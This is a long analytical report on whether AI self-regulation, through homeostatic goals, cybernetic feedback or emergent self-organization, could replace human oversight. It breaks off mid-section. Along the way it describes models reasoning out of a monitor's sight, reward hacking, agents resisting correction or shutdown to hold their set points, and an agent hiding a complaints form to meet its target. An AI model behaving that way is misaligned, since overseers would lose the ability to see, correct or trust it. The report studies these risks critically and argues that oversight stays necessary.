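# Can AI systems regulate themselves? Evaluating alignment proposals that replace oversight with emergent self-regulation

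## What explicit oversight is and what would replace it

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and keep doing it as the systems grow more capable. Most of its working methods give someone control over the system. During training, people (or a model standing in for them) rate the system's answers, and developers adjust it towards answers that score well. After release, developers and their customers monitor the system and block or undo what they do not like. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, whose text appears in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), also requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while those systems are in use.

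A smaller group of proposals is based instead on the idea that AI systems could stay in line with nobody watching and correcting them. The analogies are to bodies that hold their temperature, markets, ecosystems, and villages that look after their own fisheries. Whether this could work depends on the mechanism, and a few terms help tell the mechanisms apart.

### The supervisor and the thermostat

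Explicit oversight means that someone, or a system acting for them, observes an AI system's behaviour, judges it against a standard and can correct or stop it. For example, a shop might use an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to read customers' messages, look up their orders and pay refunds. A supervisor reads the agent's log, checks each refund against company policy, cancels the wrong ones and can switch the agent off.

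The words "or a system acting for them" matter because developers now typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute. This is still explicit oversight even though no human is watching, because the monitor applies a standard that people gave it and acts on their behalf. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight more narrowly, as a deliberate human activity that "does not arise incidentally", in which designated people monitor a system and intervene to reduce risk. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) counts audits before deployment and investigations after an incident as oversight, as well as monitoring while a system runs.

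A thermostat controls a room's temperature without anyone watching. When the temperature drops below 20 degrees, a sensor closes a switch and the heater comes on; when the room is warm enough, the heater goes off. This is self-regulation, which means keeping behaviour within a range through processes inside the system or population, without correction from outside. The temperature is the regulated variable, the quantity that the process keeps within limits, and 20 degrees is the set point, its target value.

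A thermostat regulates itself, but its behaviour is not emergent, because an engineer built the switch to do exactly this. Behaviour is emergent when it arises from the interaction of a system's parts and no one wrote it into any of them. A traffic jam is emergent, since no driver intends it, but it regulates nothing that anyone cares about. So a system can have either self-regulation or emergence without the other, and having both does not make it safe. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) observed agents with no assigned goals sharing energy with their neighbours and, in some models, killing them for it. They see such behaviour as a possible foundation for "ecological and self-organizing alignment".

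### Four functions

The supervisor in the shop has four functions: setting the standard, observing, judging and correcting. *Regulation in the Age of Governance* (Scott, 2004), a survey of how societies keep order with and without state law, draws a similar list from control theory. It says any system of control has a standard or goal, some means of monitoring what happens and comparing it with that standard, and some action that brings behaviour back towards it. This report treats monitoring and comparing as two functions, observing and judging, because they can fail separately. For example, a shop can keep perfect logs but have a reviewer who cannot recognise a fraudulent refund.

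*Controlling the New Media* (Murray and Scott, 2002), an article on regulating the early internet, examines who performs such functions when no authority does. The table below places its answers for competition and community beside the supervisor and the thermostat, and adds a separate row for judging.

| Function | Supervisor | Thermostat | Competition | Community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Company policy | The dial, turned by a person | The price and quality that buyers look for | Social norms |
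| Observing | Reading the log | Sensor | Scattered buyers | Everyday contact |
| Judging | Comparing refund with policy | Switch | Each buyer's comparison of offers | Opinion of peers |
| Correcting | Cancelling, switching off | Heater | Many separate decisions to buy or leave | Disapproval, ostracism |

A replacement for oversight has to do the job in every row. If it misses one, either people keep doing that job or nobody does. For example, buyers in a market have plenty of power to correct AI services because they can leave, but if they cannot tell a safe service from a dangerous one, they cannot direct that power at the dangerous ones.

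The standard is the row that people most easily overlook. Murray and Scott illustrate this with a concrete parking bollard, which legal scholars like to cite as a rule that enforces itself. The bollard detects and stops cars without further help, but people decided that cars should not park there and installed it. Likewise, a person sets the thermostat's dial.

Different bodies can perform these functions. Scott observes that in most rich countries legislatures make the rules, agencies and private bodies monitor, and courts keep the power to punish. An automatic process could therefore do the observing and correcting while people do the judging, and many of the proposals do something like this.

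One might object that the list is too mechanical, and that good oversight depends on who does it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) repeats an account on which an overseer is effective only with causal power, epistemic access (knowing what is going on), self-control and fitting intentions. Power and knowledge carry over to a mechanism as its ability to correct and to observe, but intentions do not. A thermostat holds whatever temperature it is set to, while a supervisor who notices that the refund policy is producing cruel results can say so or depart from it.

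### Why people look for a replacement

The main complaint against oversight is that it uses up human attention, which does not grow with the number of agents. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two roles for a person overseeing decisions. A "human in the loop" must approve a decision before it takes effect, while a "human on the loop" lets decisions go ahead by default and may step in to change one.

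Large numbers of fast agents are a problem for both gates and switches. A reviewer who spends thirty seconds on each action can review 960 in an eight-hour day. An agent that acts once a second takes that many actions in sixteen minutes. If the reviewer is a gate, the agent has to work at her pace, which removes most of the reason for having it. If she is a switch, she reviews almost none of its actions. Baum and Laux mention a car's automatic emergency braking, where even one action is too fast for a person to intervene.

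Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, sees the same problem in training from human feedback, which assumes that people can judge a representative sample of what a system does. He thinks they cannot do this for an agent that works through thousands of steps. If so, this training gives the least assurance for the most autonomous systems.

Evaluators also make mistakes, and training can exploit them. Developers who train on human feedback usually fit a second model, called a reward model, to people's ratings, and then train the AI system to score well on it. This training favours whatever scores well, including behaviour that only looks good to the reward model, a failure known as reward hacking. Chai treats it as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The AI Act warns that human overseers may rely too much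 on a machine's output, a tendency called automation bias. Gaube and colleagues add that overseers can introduce errors as well as miss them, and that a badly designed arrangement makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. That last case seems to me the worst in practice, because everyone else believes that somebody is in control.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. This gave overseers an unusual advantage until recently, but AISI reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in its pre-release tests. In those tests, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, without writing out its working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed problems that would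 take about 6.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect the trend to continue. They found that models that predict text better can also reason better without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning (training by reward) can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. They call measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would do.

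All this is a reason to look for alternatives to oversight, but it isn't evidence that they work. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that because nobody has solved alignment, oversight becomes more important as it becomes harder. The loss of visibility would also weaken some of the alternatives. Agents that are supposed to keep each other honest have to find out what the others are doing, and hidden reasoning may be as opaque to them as to a human reviewer.

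### Replacement, reduction and relocation

Proposals in this area differ a good deal in how much they promise, and their titles are a poor guide.

A replacement claim is a claim that oversight is unnecessary. *From Oversight to Homeostasis*, a self-published monograph by Trower, describes a network in which agents need expiring digital keys to act. An agent that misbehaves cannot renew its keys and goes dormant without any "discretionary judge". *Homeostatic Alignment* (Gauthier, 2026) likewise proposes safety that is "not imposed but emergent".

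A reduction claim is a claim that less oversight is needed. Chai argues that competition among the modules inside an AI system can reduce the work left to outside oversight, but does not remove the need for it. He compares today's methods to a city run by policemen and his own to a city laid out by an architect.

A relocation claim is the claim that oversight moves from single actions to rules and system-wide indicators. In Baum and Laux's braking example, nobody can intervene during the emergency, but a person can set the trigger distance beforehand and change it later. They call this anticipatory oversight. Gaube and colleagues describe a version that relies on indicators, in which a developer tracks an AI system's results over many cases, notices that its performance is drifting, and retrains it.

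These claims need very different amounts of evidence. To show that oversight is unnecessary, someone has to show that the mechanism fills all four rows of the table, including the standard, and continues to do so when conditions change. To show that oversight is reduced, they only have to show that fewer problems reach the overseers and that the overseers can handle those that do. A mechanism that stops a thousand petty errors but misses the one serious deception reduces the overseers' workload without reducing the danger. To show that oversight is relocated, they have to show that the rules cover the cases that matter and that the indicators move early enough for somebody to act on them.

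Baum and Laux offer a useful test for whether a proposal relocates oversight or replaces it. They count setting limits in advance as oversight only if people can inspect how the system behaves in use and revise the limits. Otherwise, the limits are simply part of the design. By this test, a proposal to write good rules once and then step back would replace oversight.

Despite its title, Trower's scheme relocates oversight rather than removing it. People seed the network's values, settle ambiguous moral cases and guard against drift, so they still set the standard and do some of the judging.

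### The argument that the proposals share

Underneath the differences there is a common argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. Some natural or social system stays in order without a supervisor.
2. A stated mechanism produces that order.
3. The same mechanism would operate among AI systems.
4. The resulting order would be good for people.

The sections that follow test these four premises for each mechanism. A proposal needs all of them, and they go wrong in different ways.

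A system that runs with little state involvement can still have an overseer. Scott notes many cases of well-ordered economic and social life where the state does little. Scott also notes that self-regulatory bodies, such as those that trades set up for themselves, often make the rules, monitor the members and impose the penalties within a single organisation, whereas state agencies rarely do all three. This is explicit oversight under private management, so it is a mistake to cite such a body as a model for AI without oversight.

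The mechanism matters because order can have several causes at once. Scott describes Friedrich Hayek's view that the market is a spontaneous order, which specific commands would disrupt and governments can improve only by adjusting the general rules of law. Even on this view, contract and property law support the market. If prices and courts together keep traders honest, an experiment with prices alone tests a different mechanism.

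Whether a mechanism would carry over to AI systems depends on why it works. Murray and Scott describe how internet users in the 1990s loudly condemned "cybersquatters", people who registered the names of well-known companies as web addresses in order to sell them to those companies. The condemnation made no difference, because being an outcast online did not affect the squatters' everyday lives. They were stopped by a compulsory arbitration scheme that everyone who registers a name has to accept by contract. Exclusion might have just as little effect on an AI agent if its operator can restart it under another name.

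The remaining premise is that the order would be good for people, which the other three do not establish. A cartel can be orderly and still harm its customers, and a thermostat can hold a room at an uncomfortable 35 degrees. For the order to suit people, either somebody has to choose its target with people in mind, or the agents' interactions have to settle on one that happens to suit them. The first option brings back a human standard-setter, and the second needs its own argument.

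## Feedback and homeostasis

A thermostat uses negative feedback. It measures how far the temperature is from a target and acts to reduce the difference. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula u(t) = K(r(t) − y(t)), where r(t) is the target, y(t) is the reading at time t, K is the strength of the correction and u(t) is the correction. With a target of 20 degrees, a reading of 18 and a K of 3, the correction is 6 units of heat. When the reading reaches 20, the correction is zero. Positive feedback increases the deviation, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker.

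Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other conditions within the range it can survive. Several people have proposed building AI systems that regulate themselves in the same way. Much of the theory behind these proposals comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

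### The homeostat

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, defines survival with the example of a mouse and a cat. The mouse can crouch, run or turn its head and still be alive, but it cannot be in four separate pieces. Ashby lists the states that count as "living", and the mouse has survived the cat if it is still in one of them afterwards. The list is usually defined by a few measurements, which he calls the essential variables. The organism is alive as long as these stay within assigned limits.

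In the 1940s Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that could find its own way back to such limits. It worked like this:

1. The machine had four units, each with a pivoting magnet. The position of each magnet set a current that pushed on the other magnets, so every unit affected every other.
2. Each magnet had a permitted range around its centre. Its position was the essential variable.
3. While the magnets stayed in range, the wiring stayed as it was, and ordinary feedback dealt with small pushes.
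4. When a magnet left its range, a switch in that unit moved to another setting, which changed the strength and direction of the currents coming in. Ashby had filled the settings with random values, so the new wiring was a blind guess.
5. If the guess was bad, the magnet stayed out of range and the switch moved again.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* explains that Ashby's machine "comes to rest only when" it has found a behaviour that keeps the variable within the desired limits. Each of its four units had 25 settings, giving 390,625 (25⁴) possible wirings, according to Strix Research's *Ashby Design for a Brain*. If an experimenter reversed a connection, the machine would search until it was steady again. Ashby called this ultrastability, and it requires a fast loop that corrects small deviations and a slow loop that changes the fast one when it keeps failing.

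The homeostat is good evidence that self-regulation can be emergent. Nobody chose its final wiring, and nobody supervised or corrected it. However, it tries new wiring only after a variable has left its limits. This is harmless when the variable is the angle of a magnet, but a company that let its AI agents find safe behaviour in this way would have to accept every unsafe behaviour they tried first.

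### Who chose the limits

Ashby's homeostat found its own wiring, but Ashby set its limits. His textbook example of a regulator is a water bath with a thermostat, and he describes the range of 36 to 37 degrees as "what is desired", which means that somebody desires it. *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* (Battle, 2015) quotes a passage in which Ashby imagined a homeostat on wheels, "with its critical states set" so that it would move toward bright light, and the same machine would move toward the dark if those limits were set the other way.

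Biology looks like a better precedent for regulation without a designer, since no one sets the limits of a living body. Those limits come from natural selection, which Ashby says favours gene patterns that put a good regulator between the world's dangers and the essential variables, because those patterns last. The limits therefore suit the survival of the genes and need not suit anyone else. In Ashby's example, a cat is as well regulated as the mouse it eats. Even in Daisyworld, a simulated planet where daisies hold the temperature steady, that temperature suits daisies.

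The same choice arises for AI. If people pick the essential variables, they are still setting the standard, and the proposal removes only some of the other three functions of oversight. If the variables instead emerge from selection among AI systems, they will be whatever helps those systems persist. Ashby argued in 1962 that any isolated system with unchanging laws will in time produce "organisms" adapted to their surroundings, but "adapted" here means only that they are good at persisting, so they could still harm people.

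### Requisite variety

Ashby also proved a limit on what any regulator can achieve, the law of requisite variety. The variety of a set is the number of different things in it, usually expressed as a logarithm. If V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) that of the regulator's responses and V(E) that of the outcomes, then

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R).

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* also subtracts a term K for buffering. Buffering is passive protection, such as a thick wall, that absorbs some disturbances before the regulator has to act.

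Suppose the regulator has two responses, A and B, to eight possible disturbances. Under either response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, labeled a to h in the table.

| Disturbance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome if the response is A | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
| Outcome if the response is B | e | f | g | h | a | b | c | d |

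The regulator sees the disturbance and picks a row, A or B, as its response. With only two responses for eight disturbances, it must use one of them for at least four disturbances, which lead to at least four different outcomes. It therefore cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below four. It can achieve four by answering disturbances 1 to 4 with A and the rest with B, which leaves only outcomes a, b, c and d. In base-2 logarithms, the variety is 3 for the disturbances, 1 for the responses and at least 2 for the outcomes, which corresponds to 2² = 4 outcomes.

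An advanced AI system can sometimes do far more things than its overseers have responses for, but it doesn't follow that oversight from outside must fail and regulation has to come from within.

The law applies to every regulator, so a conscience built into the AI system, or a population of other AI systems, also needs enough responses for the disturbances it faces. Supporters of internal regulation could reply that an internal regulator has more variety than a human because it runs at the system's own speed and sees more of what is going on. That may well be true of some systems, but it does not follow from the law and would have to be measured. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent also needs enough distinct internal states. A refund agent with fifty possible actions cannot prevent fraud if it cannot tell a fraudulent claim from an honest one.

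For another, the law is about the number of outcomes, not their quality. In the table, a regulator that answers disturbances 1 to 4 with B and the rest with A also gets down to four outcomes, but they are e, f, g and h. Even if a to d are harmless and e to h are disasters, both regulators are equally good by Ashby's measure.

The off switch is also a problem for the argument, because it violates the assumption behind the table. If the table had a third row, "stop", with the same outcome under all eight disturbances, an overseer could use that single response to hold the outcome constant without understanding the disturbance. Stopping also halts the work, and it fails if the harm has already happened or the system can prevent the stop. Still, people who cannot match an AI system's range of actions may be able to halt it. Ashby's law does prevent them from steering it finely with only a handful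 of responses.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists variety as one of four conditions for being in control. The others are the ability to set and reset goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting; and parts whose goals agree well enough with the goals of the whole. An internal regulator with enormous variety could still fail to meet any of the other three.

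### The good regulator theorem

The title of Conant and Ashby's (1970) *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* is easy to misread. The paper considers a system that takes various states with known probabilities, and a regulator that responds with actions. The state and the action together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes. Entropy measures how scattered the outcomes are: H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. It is zero when the same outcome always occurs.

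The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in one state of the system, an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome 1 and sometimes one that leads to outcome 2. Shifting some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would make the outcomes less scattered and lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can use just one of them. The simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in a given state, and this mapping from the system's states to the regulator's actions is all that Conant and Ashby mean by a "model".

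Conant and Ashby's theorem proves much less than the title of their paper suggests. A rule such as "if cold, heat" counts as a model in their sense. So does a regulator that senses nothing and always takes the same action, provided that action gives the same outcome in every state. The theorem also covers only the simplest optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby note that other optimal regulators may not be models, though these are needlessly complex. The proof does not cover regulators that are merely good enough.

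The theorem uses "good" in an equally weak sense. The paper begins with an airport and a set of good events that regulation should bring about, but its proof measures success by entropy instead. A control tower that made every plane crash would have an outcome entropy of zero, the best possible score. So the theorem does not imply that an AI system that regulates itself well must contain a model of human values, or that people need a complete model of an AI system before they can oversee it.

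For safety, a distinction that Conant and Ashby make seems more useful than their theorem. A cow has a centre in its brain that generates heat when its blood cools. They call this error-controlled regulation, because the blood has to cool first. But nerves in the cow's skin also detect cold air, so in a freezing wind it starts to warm itself before its blood cools. This is cause-controlled regulation, and in principle it can be perfect, whereas error-controlled regulation always leaves some variation in the outcome. Waiting for the error is fine with a refund agent that is slightly too generous, but not with an agent that might publish the shop's customer records, because the feedback would come only after the damage was done.

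### Correcting too late

Delay can make feedback harmful even when every individual error is small. Let x(t) be the deviation from the target at step t, and let the regulator subtract k times the deviation that it reads. With a fresh reading,

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t) = (1 − k)·x(t).

Each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − k, so the deviation shrinks toward zero as long as k is between 0 and 2. At k = 1, it reaches zero in one step. When k is between 1 and 2, the regulator overshoots, but by less each time.

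If the reading is one step old, the rule becomes

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1).

Substituting x(t) = λᵗ gives λ² − λ + k = 0, and both values of λ are smaller than 1 in size only when k is between 0 and 1. One step of delay therefore halves the range of strengths that work. The table shows both rules with k = 1.2 and a starting deviation of 10. The second rule also uses an earlier reading, which is set to 10.

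| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh reading | 10 | −2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading one step old | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 12.9 | −10.1 | −25.5 |

At step 1 the deviation is already −2, but the regulator is still reacting to the old reading of 10 and pushes it down by another 12, to −14. The swings then get bigger. Stronger corrections would make this worse, while gentler corrections or earlier readings would fix it.

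A human reviewer is usually slower than a process inside the machine, which is a fair point in favour of internal regulation. But moving the regulator inside removes only the reviewer's share of the delay. If a shop learns of fraudulent refunds when its accounts are settled a month later, an internal regulator that relies on those accounts is also a month behind. Chin and colleagues list lagging indicators and badly timed actions among the ways to lose control, and both can occur in a loop with no people in it.

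### Bounded goals

The most developed proposal for AI systems with homeostatic goals comes from Pihlakas, in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*. He starts from a standard worry about agents that maximise a single quantity without limit. The usual illustration is an imaginary AI system that keeps making paperclips at the expense of everything else. Animals don't behave like this, because too much food is bad for them as well as too little. Pihlakas would therefore give an AI system several goals at once, each with a set point, and penalise it for missing a set point in either direction. In symbols, the agent's score is

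U = −[w₁(x₁ − s₁)² + w₂(x₂ − s₂)² + …],

where each x is the current level of something, s is its set point and w is its importance.

Squaring the penalties gives an agent a reason to balance its goals. Suppose an animal needs 10 units of food and 10 of water, with equal weights. If its score were the total, 20 units of food and no water would be as good as 10 of each. With squared penalties, the balanced diet scores 0 and the other scores −200. The further one need falls behind, the more the agent gains from attending to it. Once every variable is at its set point, the agent has nothing more to gain, so an agent with a target of 100 paperclips makes about 100 and then stops.

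Pihlakas also expects such an agent to accept correction and shutdown more readily, but this part of the argument is weaker. An agent that judges the future by its present set points has a reason to resist a person who wants to change them, as it would any other disturbance. It also has a reason to resist shutdown, which would stop it from holding its variables steady. Pihlakas deals with this by having the agent assume "by design" that its targets may change, and by adding goals such as being agreeable and not harming its operators. Those additions might work, but the agent would then be correctable because of them rather than because its goals are bounded.

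A more basic objection is that a bounded goal can still be the wrong goal. If the shop gave its refund agent a set point of zero complaints a day, the agent could reach it by hiding the complaints form. It would then stop acting because it had met its target, even though customers were still without their money. The squared penalty would even make it resist anyone who tried to put the form back.

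Bounded goals still remove one motive for excess. An agent that maximizes something always has a use for more money, computing power and influence. An agent with a modest target has much less use for them once it reaches that target, so it is likely to do less damage even when the target is wrong. Pihlakas says that such an agent might seriously harm a person but is less likely to affect entire nations. That seems right for harm caused by overshooting, and it is a real advantage. It does not cover an agent that takes drastic steps to reach its target, or one that uses unlimited resources to make sure it stays there. Pihlakas sees a similar danger in an AI system with too strong a safety constraint, which could devote enormous resources to checking that it is perfectly safe, so he wants diminishing returns on the checking as well.

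The problems Pihlakas lists as unsolved leave much for people to do. Someone has to combine bounded goals with those that have no natural upper limit, such as earning money, and decide which constraints are absolute. When several homeostatic agents share a world and disturb each other's set points, he thinks the answer is probably a hierarchy of authority with audits of those higher up, which is explicit oversight. His proposal is best read as a claim that homeostasis reduces the need for oversight. People would still choose and revise the targets, but they would have fewer extreme actions to worry about.

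### Nested controllers

Other designs borrow from the viable system model, which the British management theorist Stafford Beer developed from Ashby's work to describe how organisations survive. It divides an organisation into five functions. System 1 is the units that do the work, System 2 coordinates them, System 3 manages them from day to day, System 4 monitors the environment and plans ahead, and System 5 maintains the organisation's identity and policy. Each working unit contains the same five functions on a smaller scale. The units handle most disturbances themselves and pass only the rest up, so a small head office can run a large company despite the law of requisite variety.

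*Proposal: A Viable System Model (VSM) Architecture for Inner Alignment* describes ConsciOS, which applies Beer's model to a single AI agent. The lowest of its three controllers handles quick reactions and covers Beer's Systems 1 to 3. The middle one, System 4, chooses between policies by how well they cohere with the agent's deepest assumptions. The top one, System 5, holds safety constraints that the lower levels cannot overwrite. The agent can take complex actions only if it has been coherent over a period of time. Its designer claims that this makes the agent structurally incapable of complex covert plans.

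So far the proposal has only an outline of simulation benchmarks and no results, and its claim looks too strong even in theory. A covert plan can be coherent, so if the fixed constraints leave a gap, or the agent has learned a distorted version of them, a harmful plan could pass the test with a high score. Because the constraints are immutable, nobody can repair them after the agent is in use. They therefore fail Baum and Laux's test for oversight, so the proposal comes closer than anything in Beer to claiming that self-regulation can replace oversight. Beer's System 5 is normally a board of people, who can change their minds.

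Wang and colleagues propose a more cautious design for agents that gradually drift from their task over thousands of steps. Like the homeostat, the design has two loops. The fast loop keeps repeating the original instructions to the agent and triggers a new plan when the agent drifts too far. If drift persists, the slow loop reformulates the goal, breaks it into parts or refers the decision to a human overseer. Because a person still decides the cases that the system cannot settle, this is another reduction claim.

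There is a little experimental work on such machinery. In *The Pro-Action Operator*, Gerpe connected six coupled thermostats to language models and described the thermostats' state in each model's prompt, without telling the model what to do. The models then played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. In a 920-cell benchmark with models from three providers, the full design cooperated more with some opponents than with others. This supports Gerpe's modest claim that the coupling is feasible, but a game of this kind can hardly show whether the coupling makes an agent safer.

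### Language models on homeostatic tasks

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) directly tested whether language models can keep to bounded targets. They gave four simple tasks to two small models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, with ten trials of 100 steps each. At every step, the model saw the current numbers, its latest reward and all its earlier choices as text, then answered with how much to consume or harvest.

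The simplest homeostatic task had one variable, which drifted up and down at random. Eating raised it, and when it was too high, the model only had to eat nothing and wait. Both models largely succeeded. The next task had two such variables, each with a target of 100 and its own food. The variables were independent, so the models could have treated the task as two copies of the first. Instead, both models sometimes drove one variable far past its target.

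In one trial GPT-4o mini kept both variables close to their targets for about 40 steps. Then it began to consume too much of the second, which finished 227 above target. In its most extreme trial the second variable was already 301 above target at step 30, so the model should have consumed nothing. Instead it consumed 15 units, then 20, 25 and 30, and with a few interruptions it kept increasing the amount by 5 until it reached 325 units a step. The variable ended 10,978 above its target of 100. A program that consumed only enough to make up any shortfall would have done the task almost perfectly.

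The models made similar or milder errors in the other two tasks. In one, they harvested a crop that regrew. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, while GPT-4o mini let the stock fill up and then took too little, cycling pointlessly through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units. In the other, a model divided ten units per step between two goals with diminishing returns, so an even split was best. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to the first goal from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 units for that goal and 154 for the other. A hint that balance was beneficial improved the results, but even then GPT-4o mini once finished with 125 units for one goal and 1,105 for the other.

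The most interesting of several explanations Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest is that the models copied the pattern of their own recent actions and paid less and less attention to the instructions. If so, the history that should have helped the models learn from their mistakes worked as positive feedback, and each excessive amount made a larger one more likely. They also suspect that training by adding up rewards favours pushing one goal to the extreme. They did not test either idea. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models usually did not recover after flipping into this behaviour.

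It is hard to tell how common the failures were, because the researchers published examples and raw logs instead of average scores. Failures began at different steps and on different variables, which averages would have hidden. Some trials went well to the end. Both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so the results are a poor guide to what a frontier model would do today. The finding about when failures begin is more likely to last. One run went wrong only after 40 steps, so a 30-step test would have missed the failure.

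BioBlue also does not test Pihlakas's own proposal. It described bounded rewards in a prompt to models already trained in other ways, whereas he wants the bounded goals built into the system. Testing his proposal would require training two otherwise identical agents, one with squared penalties for deviating from set points and one with rewards that simply add up, and running both long enough to see whether either drifts.

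## Self-organization without a designer

Homeostatic designs need someone to choose their targets. A more radical idea is to set no targets and rely on good order to form as many AI agents interact. This would be self-organization, which Gershenson (2014), in *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization*, describes as local interactions producing a system-wide pattern without central or external control. In a flock of birds, for example, each bird reacts to the birds near it, and the flock turns together without a leader.

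A system that organizes itself settles into an attractor, a state or set of states towards which it moves from many starting points. A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from anywhere on the side, so the bottom is an attractor, and the inside of the bowl is its basin of attraction. A surface with two hollows has two attractors, and the marble's starting point determines which one it settles in.

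### Settling is not regulating

Suppose that many shops use refund agents, and that an agent that makes a mistake either reports it to the shop or hides it. Each day, every agent looks at three others at random and does what most of them did. If a share p of the agents reports mistakes today, tomorrow's share is

p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which is the probability that at least two of the three report. The table shows the percentage of agents that report in two populations with different starting points.

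| Day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population starting at 60% | 60 | 65 | 72 | 80 | 90 | 97 | 99.8 |
| Population starting at 40% | 40 | 35 | 28 | 20 | 10 | 3 | 0.2 |

Both populations settle within a week, one on reporting mistakes and the other on hiding them. The rule cannot favour the outcome that is better for people, because swapping "report" and "hide" leaves the formula unchanged.

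If something knocks the honest population down to 70% honest, it climbs back, but the dishonest population recovers just as reliably from a burst of honesty. This recovery is not regulation, because the agents compare themselves only with each other, whereas a thermostat compares the room with a temperature that somebody chose.

Measures of self-organization do not distinguish between the two outcomes either. Gershenson treats self-organization as the inverse of entropy, and entropy is zero whether every agent reports or every agent hides, just as it was when the control tower made every plane crash.

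### Ashby on order and goodness

In *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), Ashby explained why he expected order to arise in any isolated system with fixed laws. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* reproduces the core of the argument. Most of a system's states are not equilibria, so the system leaves them, but it stays in an equilibrium once it reaches one. It therefore moves from a large number of states to a small number, rejecting some and keeping others. Ashby concluded that "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection".

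One of his examples is a computer whose memory contains random digits. The computer repeatedly picks two digits, multiplies them and replaces the first with the last digit of the product. If it picks 7 and 4, the product is 28, so the 7 becomes an 8. Any number times an even number is even, so even digits gradually replace the odd ones. Zeros then replace all the other digits, because any number times zero is zero. Nobody designed the system to favor zeros. They are perfectly adapted to its multiplication rule, but a memory full of zeros is useless.

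The argument is not quite as general as Ashby thought. The statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in his notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* that some chaotic systems wander over nearly all their possible states and never settle. He would replace "equilibrium" with "attractor" and work out where the results fail. Populations of AI agents also fit Ashby's conditions badly, because they are not isolated from people, who keep giving them new tasks, and the laws they follow change whenever a developer replaces the model.

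Ashby held that any organization, including one that arises without a designer, can be good only relative to an environment and a criterion. Even memory can be a disadvantage. In his example, poisoners put out wholesome food for rats for three days and poisoned food on the fourth. A rat that remembers the first three days eats its fill and dies, while a rat with no memory is still suspicious, takes only a nibble and lives.

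This is a serious problem for the fourth premise of the shared argument, that the resulting order would be good for people. If Ashby is right, nobody can establish that premise by studying the agents alone. Its defenders also have to specify which people the order would be good for, by what criterion and in what surroundings, because the answer can change while the agents stay the same. For example, approving small refunds without questions is good for a shop when its customers are honest, but can ruin it once fraudsters find out.

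Ashby also distinguished two meanings of "self-organizing", in a passage quoted in *More on self-organisation varieties* (Berrisford, 2017). In the first, separate parts join up, which Ashby found "perfectly straightforward". In the second, a system changes from a bad way of behaving to a good one. He held that no machine can do this alone, and that if one appears to, another machine is changing it. In the homeostat, for instance, the switches changed the wiring.

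This argument does not prove that AI systems need human supervisors, because the second machine could be anything, including the surroundings. Shalizi also notes that the argument depends on an unusual definition of "organization". Ashby used the word to mean the rule that takes a system from its present state to its next one. Under this definition, a rule that appears to change itself is really part of a larger, fixed rule. Still, if someone expects AI agents to improve on their own, it is reasonable to ask what outside the agents would push them towards better behaviour.

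### Conventions among language models

Language models can form a shared convention without a leader, at least in a simple game. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had populations of 24 agents, all copies of one model, play the naming game. At each step the researchers paired two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its own last five rounds, but its prompt did not mention a population, and it got no points for wider agreement.

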